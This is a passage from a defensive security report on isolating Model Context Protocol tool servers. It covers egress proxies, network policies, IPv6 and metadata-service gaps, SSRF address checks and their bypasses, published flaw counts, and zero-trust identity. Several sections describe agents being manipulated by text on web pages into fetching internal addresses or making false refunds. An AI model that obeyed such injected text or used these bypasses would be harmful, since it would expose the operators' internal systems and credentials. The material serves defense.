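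A default-deny egress policy blocks name lookups, so most operators add a rule that allows the cluster's name server, as the policy above does. The tool server can then look up any name, and name-based policies are not meant to restrict this. An attacker can hide data in the names the server looks up, which leaves a small way out of the network. AWS firewall groups cannot block these lookups; AWS's *Security group rules* directs operators to a separate DNS firewall that filters them. For the fetch server, the operator can more simply delete the name-server rule and give the server the proxy's numeric address, because the proxy looks up the addresses of web pages itself.

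The egress proxy has the most information about each request. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* applies an ordered list of rules on host, path and request type, and denies any request that no rule matches. This let the developers allow model downloads but block datasets, where an agent in training might have found the answer to its task. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to filter by path, and without decryption it would have to rely on the host name that the client supplies.

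### ToolHive and Obot

ToolHive sets up a similar arrangement for every server it runs. According to Stacklok's *Network isolation*, each tool server's container connects only to its own internal network. An egress proxy and a DNS server run in separate containers that connect to both that network and a shared external one. If the tool server accepts calls over HTTP, ToolHive adds an ingress proxy, which by default accepts calls only from the server's own hostname and the local machine. Tool servers that communicate through standard input and output don't need an ingress proxy because they have no open port.

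When the tool server requests a page, the request goes to the egress proxy. The proxy checks the host and port against the server's permission profile, looks up the address and makes the connection. It also blocks the host machine's own addresses unless the operator passes a flag to allow them. That flag opens every port on the host machine, whatever ports the profile lists, so an operator who uses it to allow access to one local database also exposes every other service on the machine.

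Isolation has been on by default since version 0.30.1, but if neither the operator nor ToolHive's registry supplies a profile, the default profile allows all outbound HTTP and HTTPS traffic except to the host machine. The example fetch server could still reach the company's build console if the proxy had a route to it. A stricter profile would prevent this for tools with a few known destinations, but blocking a page fetcher's access still depends on the proxy having no internal routes.

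ToolHive's proxy handles only HTTP and HTTPS. The ticket server probably uses its database's own protocol, and Stacklok advises switching isolation off in that case. The container stays separate from the host but loses its allowlist, which the operator needs to replace with a NetworkPolicy or a firewall rule. ToolHive also drops the default isolation if a server uses the host's network directly, and writes a warning to the log. If the operator has explicitly asked for isolation, such a server does not start, so it makes sense to ask for it explicitly even though it is the default.

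Obot, a platform that hosts MCP servers on Kubernetes, filters outbound traffic with both a built-in NetworkPolicy and a separate firewall. Obot's *MCP Server Egress Control* describes a policy that restricts access to private and reserved addresses, plus an optional list of allowed domains for each server. Obot passes this list to the firewall, which enforces it. Aviatrix's firewall is currently the only one supported. A server with a list can reach only the listed domains, over HTTPS on port 443. If a server has no list, it can contact any external domain unless the operator changes the default.

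Obot's built-in policy suits the fetch server better than its domain lists do, because the server needs the public web and no internal system. The lists suit a tool that calls one or two outside services, such as a calendar. They do not help the ticket server reach its database because Obot rejects internal names, so the operator would have to permit that connection another way. ToolHive's allowlist also suits that server poorly, so a company with all three tools would probably need NetworkPolicy or firewall rules under either product.

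### Keeping enforcement outside the server

Many programs read the address of a proxy from environment variables, which are settings a program receives when it starts. ToolHive sets these variables in every server it isolates, but programs don't have to use them. Anthropic notes that most common tools do, while the built-in fetch function of Node.js, a widely used system for running JavaScript, ignores them by default. Code on a compromised server can also ignore them.

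Traffic has to pass through a proxy only if there is no other way out of the network. On ToolHive's internal networks, a program that ignores its proxy settings can't connect, so the tool breaks and the operator finds out. On an ordinary network, the same program would connect directly, the tool would work, and the proxy's log would show nothing unusual. If the operator can't change the program, network rules can redirect its traffic to a proxy that works without any settings in the program.

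Firewall rules likewise will not stop someone who has taken over the tool server if the server has permission to change them. In Amazon's service, short-lived setup containers install the rules before the sandbox starts. These containers have permission to administer the network, but the sandbox does not, so a model's code cannot remove the rules even though it runs as root, the most powerful user account. The sandbox does share a kernel, the core of the operating system, with other pods on the machine, and Yan and colleagues do not claim that it would withstand an attack from one of them.

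Other services enforce the rules further from the sandbox. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) describes a set of small kernel programs for each sandbox that reject traffic by address, port and protocol. In *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a separate component receives each sandbox's packets and creates new connections only for those that the policy allows. This component works with both containers and small virtual machines, so the operator can strengthen either the sandbox isolation or the network isolation without rebuilding the other.

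*SNAS* (Sharma, Muralidhar and colleagues, 2026) goes furthest and plans for an attacker who controls the whole machine. The system runs customers' code at Snowflake, a data firm. For each job, a central service works out the permitted addresses and ports, signs the list, and sends it to both the machine that runs the job and a group of egress proxies. A filter on the machine checks each packet as it leaves the sandbox, and the proxy checks it again against its own copy of the list. Someone who takes over the machine can switch off the local filter but cannot forge a new list, because the signing keys never leave the central service. The published measurements cover speed and capacity but don't test the protection against a compromised machine. The design is still a good reason for the company to run the fetch server's egress proxy on a separate machine.

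### IPv6 and the metadata address

Most networks use both IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and firewalls match them separately. The range 0.0.0.0/0 covers every IPv4 address but no IPv6 address, so an operator who denies only that range on a machine with both may leave all IPv6 traffic open. The examples in Kubernetes' domain-name proposal therefore deny both 0.0.0.0/0 and its IPv6 equivalent, ::/0. Obot describes a firewall policy whose destination group is 0.0.0.0/0. An operator whose cluster uses IPv6 should test whether the firewall also blocks IPv6 traffic.

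NetworkPolicy avoids part of this problem, because a pod that a policy selects can make only the connections the policy lists, over IPv4 or IPv6. The problem remains in rules that allow a broad range with exceptions. For example, if the egress proxy's policy allows all IPv6 addresses, it has to exclude the company's internal IPv6 ranges as well as the IPv4 ones.

AWS firewall groups do not filter traffic to the metadata service, so it needs its own rule. AWS's *Limit access to the Instance Metadata Service* shows how to block a chosen user account with a local firewall rule, but suggests that allowing only the few accounts that need the service may be easier to manage. These rules apply to programs that run directly on the machine. Traffic from a pod with its own network takes a different path through the Linux firewall, so it needs a rule at the pod.

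The session token's distance limit did not protect Amazon's own sandboxes because their cluster set it to 2 instead of 1, which let pods obtain tokens. The rules that blocked all outbound traffic also blocked these requests, but two of the four large training campaigns that Yan and colleagues describe ran without those rules. The researchers deliberately did not test whether a sandbox could then collect credentials. The limit stayed at 2, so other pods without the outbound rules remained exposed.

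### Rules that blocked nothing

In one live check of Amazon's service, all six pods labeled as having no outbound access could reach the internet. The rules that block access came from a modified version of the software that creates pods, not from the label, and a different version had created these six. All 2,540 pods with the same label already in the namespace had the rules, so a spot check of them would have found nothing wrong. The software now applies the label only after it has installed the rules.

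A strict network setting can also fail to block access. Anthropic's sandbox-runtime limits the files and network destinations available to a program. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, reports that versions before 0.0.16 did not properly enforce the network limits if the operator had listed no allowed domains, which should be the strictest setting. The notice rates the flaw as low severity, and version 0.0.16 fixed it.

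Amazon's managed Kubernetes service has several documented gaps of this kind, mostly a matter of timing or of how a pod came into existence:

- In standard mode, AWS lets a new pod start with all traffic allowed until the plugin has configured its policies.
- Strict mode starts pods with everything denied. But AWS re:Post's *AWS VPC CNI network policy architecture and troubleshooting* records that when operators deleted a pod's policies, the pod went back to allowing everything, until version 1.19.3 of the plugin fixed the fault.
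- AWS's *Troubleshooting Kubernetes network policies for Amazon EKS* notes that policies apply only to pods created through a Deployment, Kubernetes' usual method for running copies of a program. A tool server that someone starts by hand could match a policy and still have open access.

Individual users run into the same trouble. For InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, Mark Bartlett tested ways to block a coding agent's network access on a home computer in November 2026. One used systemd, the program that starts services on most Linux systems, to run the agent as an ordinary user's service with network access turned off. The configuration looked right, but all the traffic got through. Bartlett also wrote a firewall rule meant to restrict only the agent, but it disrupted every other user's connections. Checking only whether the agent's traffic was blocked would have missed that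 second mistake.

### Testing in pairs

A good test tries one connection that should work and one that should fail. If both work, nothing is enforcing the rules. If both fail, the test is inconclusive, because the network or the name server may be down.

Stacklok demonstrated the idea in June 2025 with a page-fetching server allowed to contact only stacklok.com. A coding assistant used the server to request one page from that site and another from anthropic.com. The stacklok.com page arrived, the proxy refused the other request, and its log recorded both. These requests test the proxy's rules, but testing whether the server can bypass the proxy requires a separate pair of requests.

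The three-server deployment needs at least these tests:

| Should work | Should fail |
|---|---|
| Ticket server connects to its database | Ticket server connects to the payments interface |
| Refund server connects to the payments interface | Refund server connects to the ticket database |
| Fetch server gets a public page through the proxy | Fetch server gets the same page directly |
| Fetch server gets a public page through the proxy | Fetch server requests the build console through the proxy |
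| Gateway calls the refund server | An unrelated pod calls the refund server |
| Administrators' network opens the cluster control interface | Each tool server opens the cluster control interface |
| An approved program on the machine contacts the metadata service | Each tool server contacts the metadata service |

The ticket and refund servers serve as controls for each other. If the refund server can connect to the payments interface when the ticket server cannot, the ticket server's failure was not caused by the interface being switched off. The deployment is small enough for the operator to try all 24 connections that the old flat network allowed, of which only two should still work. The operator should try the forbidden connections by numeric address as well as by name, and repeat them over IPv6 if the network has it.

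A forbidden connection has to fail before the target answers. The test passes if the egress proxy refuses the connection, but a login page or an "access denied" message from the build console itself means the separation has failed. The proxy's log helps testers tell which of the two responded. If a page arrives and the log has no record of the request, the server has a route that bypasses the proxy.

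Test connections have to start inside the tool server, because those from the administrator's laptop, or even from another pod on the same machine, go through different rules. Amazon's service now runs a probe inside each grading sandbox to compare the actual settings, including outbound access, with the declared ones. The researchers checked the probe by declaring wrong time limits and random seeds on 240 pods, and it rejected every one. They did not test it with a wrong network setting, the error that had caused them problems earlier. An operator can check for that error in a test environment by removing a network rule and confirming that the test paired with it reports the change.

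The tests should run again after every change, including plugin upgrades, new versions of a tool server and replaced machines. Changing a rule may not affect connections that are already open, because in Kubernetes that depends on the plugin. One test should hold a connection open, withdraw its permission and check whether it stays open. In *Avalon-M1*, a request to change a sandbox's policy finishes only when the new policy is in force and the proxy has closed every connection made under the old one.

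Operators cannot tell from the Kubernetes API when a network plugin has finished applying a policy. The Kubernetes documentation suggests using a setup container to delay a program until the destinations it needs are reachable. The operator can have the same container also wait until a forbidden destination can no longer be reached, so that the tool server doesn't start before the policy takes effect.

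## The case for checking addresses inside the tool server

Network rules protect a tool server only if someone controls the network it runs on. A person who installs a page fetcher on a laptop usually has no cluster, egress proxy or colleague to write firewall policies. Padilla (2026) notes in *Exposed by Design*, a study of MCP servers on the public internet, that most MCP servers in use may run locally. The tool's developers can protect these users by making the tool check each address before contacting it.

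Fixing a flawed page fetcher in its code helps everyone who installs the update, and the fix works the same way on a laptop as in a company's cloud. Isolating the fetcher on the network protects only that copy, so each operator who installs it has to repeat the work.

The tool's code also has information that a firewall lacks about each request. When the company's refund server connects to the payments interface, the firewall registers a permitted connection. The code can distinguish the host, which the operator chose, from the order number, which the model supplied. It can refuse an order number that would change the request's destination to the interface's settings page. An egress proxy could do the same only if it decrypted the traffic and had a rule for every page on the host.

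### A sound check, in order

A page fetcher should be able to contact any public website but no internal address. The check below parses the address, resolves the name, classifies every result, connects only to a checked result, and starts again after each redirect.

```
fetch(address, redirects_left):
    url = parse(address)
    refuse unless url.scheme is http or https
    ips = resolve(url.host)            # every IPv4 and IPv6 answer
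    refuse if ips is empty
    refuse if any ip in ips is not public
    reply = connect(ips[0], url)       # the checked address, no new lookup
    if reply is not a redirect:
        return reply
    refuse if redirects_left = 0
    return fetch(reply.new_address, redirects_left - 1)
```

The tool server parses each address before checking it because the same address can take many forms, and a search for forbidden text would miss most of them. It also checks the scheme, since some libraries accept addresses that point to files on the server's own disk.

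The tool then has to look up the name, because a harmless-looking name can resolve to an internal address. Bishop Fox's *Otto Support*, a security firm's account of recent MCP flaws, lists the ranges to refuse: private networks, the machine itself, the link-local range that contains the metadata service, and other reserved addresses. One name can have several addresses, so the tool has to check all of them against these ranges.

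Many tools check the IP address that a host name resolves to, then pass the original URL to an HTTP library, which looks up the name again. Whoever owns the domain controls the answer to each lookup and can change it in between. The tool may therefore approve a public address and connect to an internal one, a problem called DNS rebinding. Checking faster shortens the time between lookups but doesn't prevent this. The tool has to connect to the IP address it checked, while still using the host name to verify the website's certificate.

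Redirects cause a similar problem. An approved website can redirect a request to an internal address, and most HTTP libraries follow redirects automatically. According to Bishop Fox, a flaw of this kind in the AI agent OpenClaw let attackers reach internal systems through its plugin downloads.

Some tools can't do the whole check themselves. The company's egress proxy looks up names for the fetch server, so the proxy has to check the resulting addresses. A tool that drives a browser has to check more than the address it was given, because the images and scripts on a page trigger further connections.

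### Official and unofficial guidance

The Model Context Protocol's security guidance recommends most of these measures, but its section on SSRF covers clients that look up login information, not tool servers that fetch pages. Clients that run on a server "must" consider the risk, but the guidance only recommends that they refuse private addresses, apply the same rules to redirects, and consider connecting to the address they checked instead of looking it up again. It also advises developers against writing their own address validation, because such code often misses the unusual notations attackers use, and suggests an egress proxy that blocks internal destinations.

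Syed's June 2026 Internet-Draft would require tool servers to check the resolved address at connection time, and it recommends that they not follow redirects by default. It also recommends egress limits that the operating system or container enforces, whatever the application does. The draft is Syed's individual work in progress, and this version's expiry date was 3 December 2026.

### How common the flaw is

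The most repeated SSRF figure from 2026 comes from BlueRock, a security company that scanned more than 7,000 publicly exposed MCP servers early in the year, according to securityhorror's *OLD BUG, NEW DELIVERY* (2026). BlueRock classed 36.7% of them as "potentially vulnerable" to SSRF. Petri's *Critical MCP Server Flaws Turn AI Assistants Into Gateways* describes the pattern as fetching without limits, which suggests that BlueRock counted servers that accept any address, even if an attack would fail. Neither account explains how BlueRock chose which servers to count.

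Later accounts dropped the word "potentially". securityhorror converts the percentage into more than 2,500 "vulnerable servers", and Bishop Fox uses the heading "Systemic SSRF Across 2,500 MCP Servers". Some of those servers may have no route to internal systems.

In January 2026, BlueRock reported that the MCP server for MarkItDown, a Microsoft program that converts documents and web pages to Markdown, would fetch any address. In BlueRock's demonstration on an AWS machine that still accepted version 1 requests to the metadata service, the server returned the credentials for the machine's role.

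Microsoft told Dark Reading, a security news site, that the scenario posed no significant risk to customers because a user would have to use the feature "outside its intended design and normal usage patterns". That is a fair answer if the user chooses the address, but an attacker who manipulates the agent can choose it even when the user has only asked for a summary of a web page.

MarkItDown's documentation, reproduced by Socket, states that the server does not support authentication and recommends that it accept connections only from the local machine. This restriction limits who can call the server, but not which systems the server can contact. Other programs on the same computer can also still call it, and OX Security's *MCP Security Alert* reports that any malicious local application could use a running MarkItDown server to read files, including keys and cloud credentials.

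In July 2026, Padilla tested 414 live servers, partly by giving their tools internal addresses and watching the replies. The automated tests reported SSRF on 29 servers (7%). Padilla calls these counts estimates because the tests rely on indirect signs and nobody has yet measured their accuracy. Padilla confirmed 68 flaws of all types by hand.

One of the confirmed cases rests on indirect evidence. A document-processing server called epwforge took 11.9 seconds to answer when its fetch tool received the metadata service's address, compared with 0.3 seconds for a baseline request. Padilla concluded that the server could reach the service, and chose not to retrieve any credentials. The delay shows that the server treated the address differently, but a connection attempt that timed out would also be slow.

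In *Hunt Them All*, Oliveira and Fiser used AI agents to search the code of more than 19,000 MCP server repositories. The first agent flagged 17,558 suspected flaws, and a second pass kept just over 15,000. The researchers drew a random sample of 2,287 from these, and another agent cut it to 438. Oliveira and Fiser checked those by hand and confirmed 93, about 4% of the 2,287. They estimate that 4% of repositories are exploitable, but the 4% is a share of suspected flaws, and one repository can have several.

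*VIPER-MCP* (Sun, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that traces a tool's arguments through its code to find possible flaws, then writes prompts and runs an agent to see whether it can trigger them. In 39,884 repositories, the system found 106 previously unknown flaws that it could trigger from start to finish. Two existing scanners did much worse in a comparison, with false positive rates of 24.6% and 43.1%, and missed more than 60% of the real flaws.

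| Source | Sample | Suspected | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlueRock, in securityhorror | Over 7,000 public servers | 36.7% open to SSRF | MarkItDown demonstrated |
| Padilla | 414 live servers | SSRF on 29 servers | 68 flaws of all types |
| Oliveira and Fiser | Over 19,000 repositories | 17,558 flaws of all types | 93 in a sample of 2,287 |
| Sun and colleagues | 39,884 repositories | Not comparable | 106 flaws of three types, including SSRF |

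None of these studies gives a confirmed rate for SSRF alone, and scanner results by themselves are a poor substitute. Schipper (2026), in *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts*, quotes a July study, *Rethinking MCP Security*, in which existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky. The researchers in that study judged those signals unreliable. Schipper's own scanner puts 63% of servers in its lowest risk band.

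The true rate across all servers is probably well below 36.7%. The rate for page fetchers is likely higher than the average, because the samples include many servers that make no web requests and so can't have the flaw.

### Mohiuddin's prediction

In May 2026, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, the independent researcher who wrote the Internet-Draft under the surname Syed, argued that the flaw was structural. If so, teams with no shared code or owner would all produce it. In October, he announced that five organizations had fixed such flaws after receiving reports: Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, France's interministerial digital directorate (DINUM) and the city government of Tangerang in Indonesia (Stanciuc, 2026, *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*).

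Google's case has the best independent documentation. MITRE's public catalogue of software flaws includes Google's own description of the flaw, CVE-2026-14540, in the entry *Server-Side Request Forgery via Unrestricted HTTP Redirection in MCP Toolbox* (2026). The toolbox, which connects agents to databases and web services, cleaned the values that a model supplied, but its HTTP client followed redirects without restriction and never checked the IP address before connecting. A model that supplied only part of a path could still send the request to a system other than the one the operator had configured.

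The flaw affected versions 0.3.0 to 1.4.0. Google rated its severity 8.0 out of 10 and credited Mohiuddin with finding it. NVD's *CVE-2026-14540 Detail* (2026), the US government's entry, gives Google's score but no separate NVD score. Google's fix added lists of allowed and blocked address ranges and a guard against DNS rebinding. Google disclosed the flaw on 31 July, before Mohiuddin announced the group of fixes in October.

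JPMorgan's documentation server had two tools that fetched content. One checked domains against an allowlist, but the other fetched any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by callers, so its own developers introduced the flaw. DINUM's server for France's open-data platform also fetched addresses supplied from outside.

Weaviate's fix shows the advantage of changing the code. A setting in its Google module was meant to point to Google's services, so Weaviate restricted it to Google's hosts. The developers could make this change once for all their users because they knew what the setting was for.

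Mohiuddin said the results were "the moment the May argument stopped being a guess". They show that very different teams make the same mistake. But the five fixes can't show how often it happens, because Mohiuddin chose which servers to examine and Stanciuc's report does not give how many were sound. Mohiuddin is also the main source for the details of the fixes, except Google's. Mohiuddin said five US federal MCP servers, including one for veterans' claims, still had open findings in October.

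### Why the checks are hard to finish

A developer can add an address check and still leave a tool able to reach internal addresses. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Auth-Fetch-Mcp package* (2026) records this for auth-fetch-mcp, a tool that fetches pages and downloads media. The tool originally contacted any address, including internal ones. GitLab rates the severity of that original flaw at 8.2 and lists version 3.0.1 as the fix.

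Version 3.0.1 had the right kind of check in the right place. It refused private and local addresses, but it missed one way of writing the local machine's IPv4 address inside an IPv6 address. The standard URL parser converted that notation to an equivalent one that the check did not recognize, so the tool passed the address on as if it were public.

Well-tested library functions don't fully solve this. The MCP Registry, a catalogue of MCP servers, fetches a key file from each publisher's website. It checked addresses when it connected, using the Go programming language's standard functions for recognizing internal addresses. GCVE (2026), a public database of flaws, reports that three kinds of IPv6 address still got through until version 1.7.7 of the Registry fixed the problem. The Registry is not a tool server, but a page fetcher written in Go could easily have the same gap.

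On 2 December 2026, OffSeq's *CVE-2026-141591* (2026) reported another case, a flaw rated 9.2 in the two mcp-fetch-server functions meant to validate addresses and their lookup results. Version 1.2.0 fixes the flaw, and OffSeq knows of no attacks that used it.

These checks all list what to refuse, so a single omission is enough to defeat them. An allowlist is safer because an omission blocks a legitimate request instead of allowing a dangerous one, and epwforge adopted one after Padilla's report. Allowlists suit tools with a few known destinations but not page fetchers, which most need an address check and are the hardest to write one for.

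Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, describe a similar history for Markdownify, another web page converter. Its first patch allowed only web addresses and refused private ones, but a user pointed out that the validation was minimal and had inherited the weaknesses of the project it came from. The researchers concluded that code repairs are often incomplete. They proposed adding security instructions to the tool description that the model reads, and having the model review its own call. With these measures, only 0.13% of 792 malicious prompts succeeded. The result is strong, but it again depends on how the model behaves, and anyone who can call the server without going through the model can still exploit the flaw in its code.

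Users also get a fix only if someone writes one, and they have to wait for it and then install it. Padilla found that some developers repaired their servers within 24 hours, while others did not answer for weeks and some had abandoned code that was still running on public servers.

### When the attacker controls the server

The strongest reply from supporters of network separation is that code on a compromised server can skip an address check, because the check is part of the program it is supposed to restrain. An attacker can compromise a server through tools that have nothing to do with fetching pages. Sun and colleagues found that bytebot, an agent that operates a computer, put a file path from the model into a system command without checking it, so an attacker could use its file-writing tool to run commands with full privileges inside the container. Even a perfect address check in a separate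 fetch tool would not have prevented this. Padilla counted 687 tools, across 640 public servers, that advertised the ability to run system commands and required no login. The count was based on the tools' names and descriptions, so some may not work as advertised.

Developers can also put the check in the wrong part of the server. Bishop Fox describes a flaw in mcp-atlassian, a server with more than four million downloads that connects agents to Atlassian's office software. The code that handled incoming connections let a caller choose where the server sent its requests, so even checks in every tool would have missed the flaw. Attackers on the same network could combine it with a file-writing flaw to run code on a developer's machine. A rule outside the server that let it contact only the company's Atlassian address would have blocked the redirected requests. Version 0.17.0 added a similar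 domain allowlist inside the server.

A network rule applies to all of these programs because it acts on the connection. By the time a packet leaves the server, the software has already parsed the address and chosen which lookup result to use. IPv6 still needs care because a gateway can later translate certain addresses into internal ones. Bishop Fox recommends network segmentation as a second defense in case validation fails, and Oliveira and Fiser recommend firewall rules against SSRF.

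This is a good reason for the company to rely on the missing route and treat the fetch server's own check as an extra barrier. For the laptop user, though, that check may be the only thing that stops a manipulated agent from reaching a local database, unless the tool runs in an isolated container, as it does under ToolHive.

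## The case for relying on identity instead of network location

Address checks and firewall rules are meant to stop unwanted requests before they arrive. Supporters of the zero trust approach assume that some will arrive anyway. They want every internal system to authenticate each caller (establish who it is) and authorize each request (check that the caller may make it). Connecting from inside the company's network gives the caller no extra access.

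*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), sets out this position and tells organizations to act as if an attacker is already on the network. It compares the older approach to an airport, where everyone who has passed one checkpoint is trusted in the boarding area. A checkpoint can't apply rules to traffic that has already passed it, so the paper recommends placing checkpoints as close as possible to each system. Under this approach, logging in to one system doesn't automatically give a caller access to another, and a caller gets only the permissions its task needs.

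Google had already tried this with its employees. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes how the company put its internal applications on the public internet behind an access proxy, which checks the user and the device on every request. An engineer in a coffee shop goes through the same checks as one in a Google office. To open the code-review tool, for example, the engineer has to belong to the engineering group and use a company-managed computer in good standing. Ward and Beyer report that large groups of employees moved to the new system with no effect on their productivity. They give no figures for break-ins before and after the move, so the paper is better evidence that a large company can work this way than that doing so is safer.

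### Identity for a program

A tool server needs a workload identity, an identity that belongs to a program instead of a person. Google built BeyondProd to give its own services such identities. As Google Cloud describes it, a central controller issues each service its own credential, and only machines whose startup software has passed a check can host the service. The credential stays with the service when it moves to another machine. A firewall rule written for an IP address, by contrast, can apply to whichever program uses that address next, although Kubernetes policies avoid much of this problem by selecting pods by label.

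Services in BeyondProd also use mutual authentication, in which each end of a connection verifies the other's identity. The company's payments interface would then confirm that the refund server was calling, and the refund server would confirm that it had reached the real payments interface.

The refund server has to identify its own callers too. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires clients to name the tool server they want a token for, and servers to reject tokens that weren't issued for them. It also recommends short-lived tokens. A thief who copies an employee's token for the ticket server therefore can't use it at the refund server, and can use it at the ticket server only until it expires. But WorkOS (2026), a company that sells login software, points out that authorization in MCP is optional. An operator who leaves it off gets none of this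 protection.

### A refund and a refusal

Suppose the company builds its payments interface on Google's pattern, and an employee asks the AI assistant to refund a customer's order. The refund server checks the employee's token, then gets a ticket from the company's login service. The ticket is a short-lived, tamper-proof statement of which employee made the request. The refund server and the payments interface connect and authenticate each other, and the server sends the order number and the ticket.

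The payments interface then checks that:

1. the refund server's certificate is valid and nobody has revoked it;
2. the refund server may call the payments interface and present employees' tickets;
3. the ticket is valid;
4. the employee may refund this order.

All four conditions hold, so the refund goes through. If any of them failed, the interface would refuse.

Now suppose text on a web page causes another employee's agent to pass the payments interface's address to the fetch server. The company's network is still flat, so the fetch server can connect to the interface. The server has a genuine certificate, but no rule allows it to call the payments interface, so the interface rejects the request.

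### The confused deputy

A program with a valid identity can still use it for the wrong person. Security engineers use the term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone else has induced to use its authority. Capital One's firewall was a confused deputy because it was entitled to its role's credentials and obtained them for an intruder.

A tool server that acts through its own account can easily become a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority on behalf of a caller who lacks it. For example, if a payments interface checked only a refund server's identity, anyone who could call the refund server could refund any order that the server could.

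MCP forbids the refund server from fixing this by forwarding the employee's token to the payments interface so that the interface applies the employee's permissions. The token was meant for the refund server. If the payments interface accepted tokens meant for other systems, an attacker who took over the ticket server could collect the tokens that employees sent to look up tickets and use them to make refunds. The receiving system may also wrongly treat a forwarded token as the tool server's own, or assume that someone has already validated it. MCP requires the refund server to obtain a separate token for the payments interface.

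Google's services do forward tickets, but a stolen ticket is not enough on its own, because the receiving service also authenticates the service that presents the ticket and checks that it may present one. Google's access proxy for employees is stricter. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) explains that the proxy removes the user's credential before it passes a request on, so the application behind it can't replay the credential.

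### Three flaws in Grafana's tool server

Grafana is a widely used program that displays data about a company's running systems. Its MCP server lets agents query that data through a service account, whose token the operator stores in the server's settings. In the summer of 2026, researchers and Grafana's developers dealt with three flaws in how the server used its authority.

Grafana disclosed the first flaw on 15 July. An outsider without a login could make the server send a request, along with the service account's token, to any host they chose. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) describes this as a confused-deputy flaw and rates its severity at 8.6 out of 10. Version 0.17.1 stopped the token from being sent to other hosts.

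Pillar Security reported two more problems on 2 August. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) explains that the server expected callers to supply a session identifier, a string that links a series of calls, and checked its format but not whether the server had ever issued it. A caller could make one up and use the tools with the service account's permissions. Pillar had earlier found the same weakness in the MCP server for Dolt, which appeared to reject callers without a login but still carried out their calls.

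*MCP Security Best Practices 2025* (2025) already prohibited servers from using sessions for authentication. On 28 July, five days before Pillar's report, Model Context Protocol (2026) retired the session header. People could mistake that header for a login, but removing it doesn't add a login to a server that lacks one.

Grafana told Pillar that the server had shipped without caller authentication, and it considered adding authentication an improvement, not a vulnerability fix. It still released version 1.1.0 on 10 August, the day it accepted the report. That version can require a token and refuse callers without one before any tool runs. The setting is optional, and if it is off while the server accepts calls from other machines, the server only logs an error.

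Pillar's other finding followed from the July repair, which protected the token but did not limit where the server could connect. A caller could still direct requests to internal systems and read the replies. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) rates this flaw at 9.1 and lists version 1.1.0 as the fix. Callers could also choose the request type and headers, which defeats the main protection in version 2 of AWS's metadata service. Fogel confirmed this in a controlled test with dummy credentials, but notes that not every Grafana deployment can reach a metadata service.

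Requiring a login would have kept outsiders from exploiting any of the three flaws, which supports the zero-trust position. But a caller with a valid login could still have redirected the server to internal systems. A network rule that let the server contact only the company's own Grafana would have blocked that, provided the rule also covered the metadata service. It would not have stopped callers who invented session identifiers, because they were after Grafana's data and used the connection the server needs.

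### Endpoints without a working check

Zero trust protects an internal system only if that system checks its callers and the check works. Operators can easily overlook a system that has no check, because nothing stops working if they forget to require a login on a build console, for example.

The risk grows with the number of systems the fetch server can reach. Suppose each system independently has a 5% chance of a missing or faulty check. On the flat network, the server can contact eight systems, so the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. If it can contact only one, the chance is 5%. The 5% chance per system is invented, and real flaws are not independent, since one fault in a shared login system can open every endpoint that uses it.

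Even Google found some programs hard to bring under its checks. Ward and Beyer expected a long tail of difficult cases, such as programs that communicate with their servers in proprietary protocols. Two years later, Cittadini and colleagues described how Google had to build encrypted tunnels for third-party software that could not present a certificate or assumed a direct connection. A smaller company with an old database console may not be able to build such tunnels. Rose and colleagues suggest placing such systems together behind one gateway, but acknowledge that it may not protect each system individually.

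They also acknowledge that if every device gets basic network access and the rest depends on identity, an attacker can still explore the network or try to overwhelm its systems with traffic, even without permission to use them.

### A valid identity and a false request

A manipulated agent causes a different problem because its identity is genuine. If an attacker persuades an agent to request a refund that the employee is allowed to make, the payments interface will approve it because the employee's token, the refund server's certificate and the ticket are all genuine.

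Rose and colleagues warned in 2020 that an attacker might trick a software agent into acting on the attacker's behalf. They were writing about agents that manage network security, but the same problem applies to an agent that makes refunds. They suggest comparing requests with past behavior. For example, if an employee who normally opens 20 to 30 personnel records a day opens more than 100, the system can raise an alert. The payments interface could flag unusual refunds in the same way, although a few false refunds of ordinary size would probably go undetected.

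Supporters of identity can fairly reply that network rules do worse here because they let every refund through, whoever requested it. The ticket at least limits a manipulated agent to what its user may do. If a support worker may refund only their own customers, and only up to $100, an attacker who manipulates that worker's agent can't refund $5,000 to someone else. The limit also partly restrains an attacker who compromises the refund server, because each refund needs a valid ticket. But that attacker can misuse the ticket of any employee who calls the server until the ticket expires.

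These limits work only if someone defines narrow permissions and the payments interface enforces them. Cittadini and colleagues found that a central proxy handles broad rules well but may be unable to decide whether a particular user may change a particular record. Google therefore combined broad rules at the proxy with detailed ones in each application. MCP's July 2026 release makes broad rules easier to enforce for tool servers, because each call now carries the tool's name in a header. A gateway can use that name to let an employee look up tickets but not issue refunds, without reading the rest of the message.

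### Segmentation within zero trust

The zero-trust texts do not recommend a flat network. Rose and colleagues describe one approach based mainly on identity, another that places systems in small network segments behind gateways, and a third in which a controller opens network paths only for approved requests. They write that a full solution "will include elements of all three approaches". They also require callers to reach internal systems only through an enforcement point, and the components that decide on access to communicate over a separate network.

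Google also kept network limits. Under BeyondCorp, office computers joined a network that connected only to the internet, a few basic services and the systems that managed their configuration. A strictly managed access list separated this network from the rest of Google's network. Google Cloud's *Mapping BeyondProd security principles to the blueprint* lists both firewall policy and workload identity as ways to ensure that services do not automatically trust each other.

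The company can therefore follow NIST and still remove the 22 connections on its flat network that no tool needs. Removing those routes is safer than relying on identity to protect them, because a missing route blocks access even if a login check is missing or faulty. The two connections that must stay open depend on identity and narrow permissions, which an attacker could bypass if the ticket or refund server held a more powerful credential than its task required.

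## Using credentials without giving tool servers access to secrets stores

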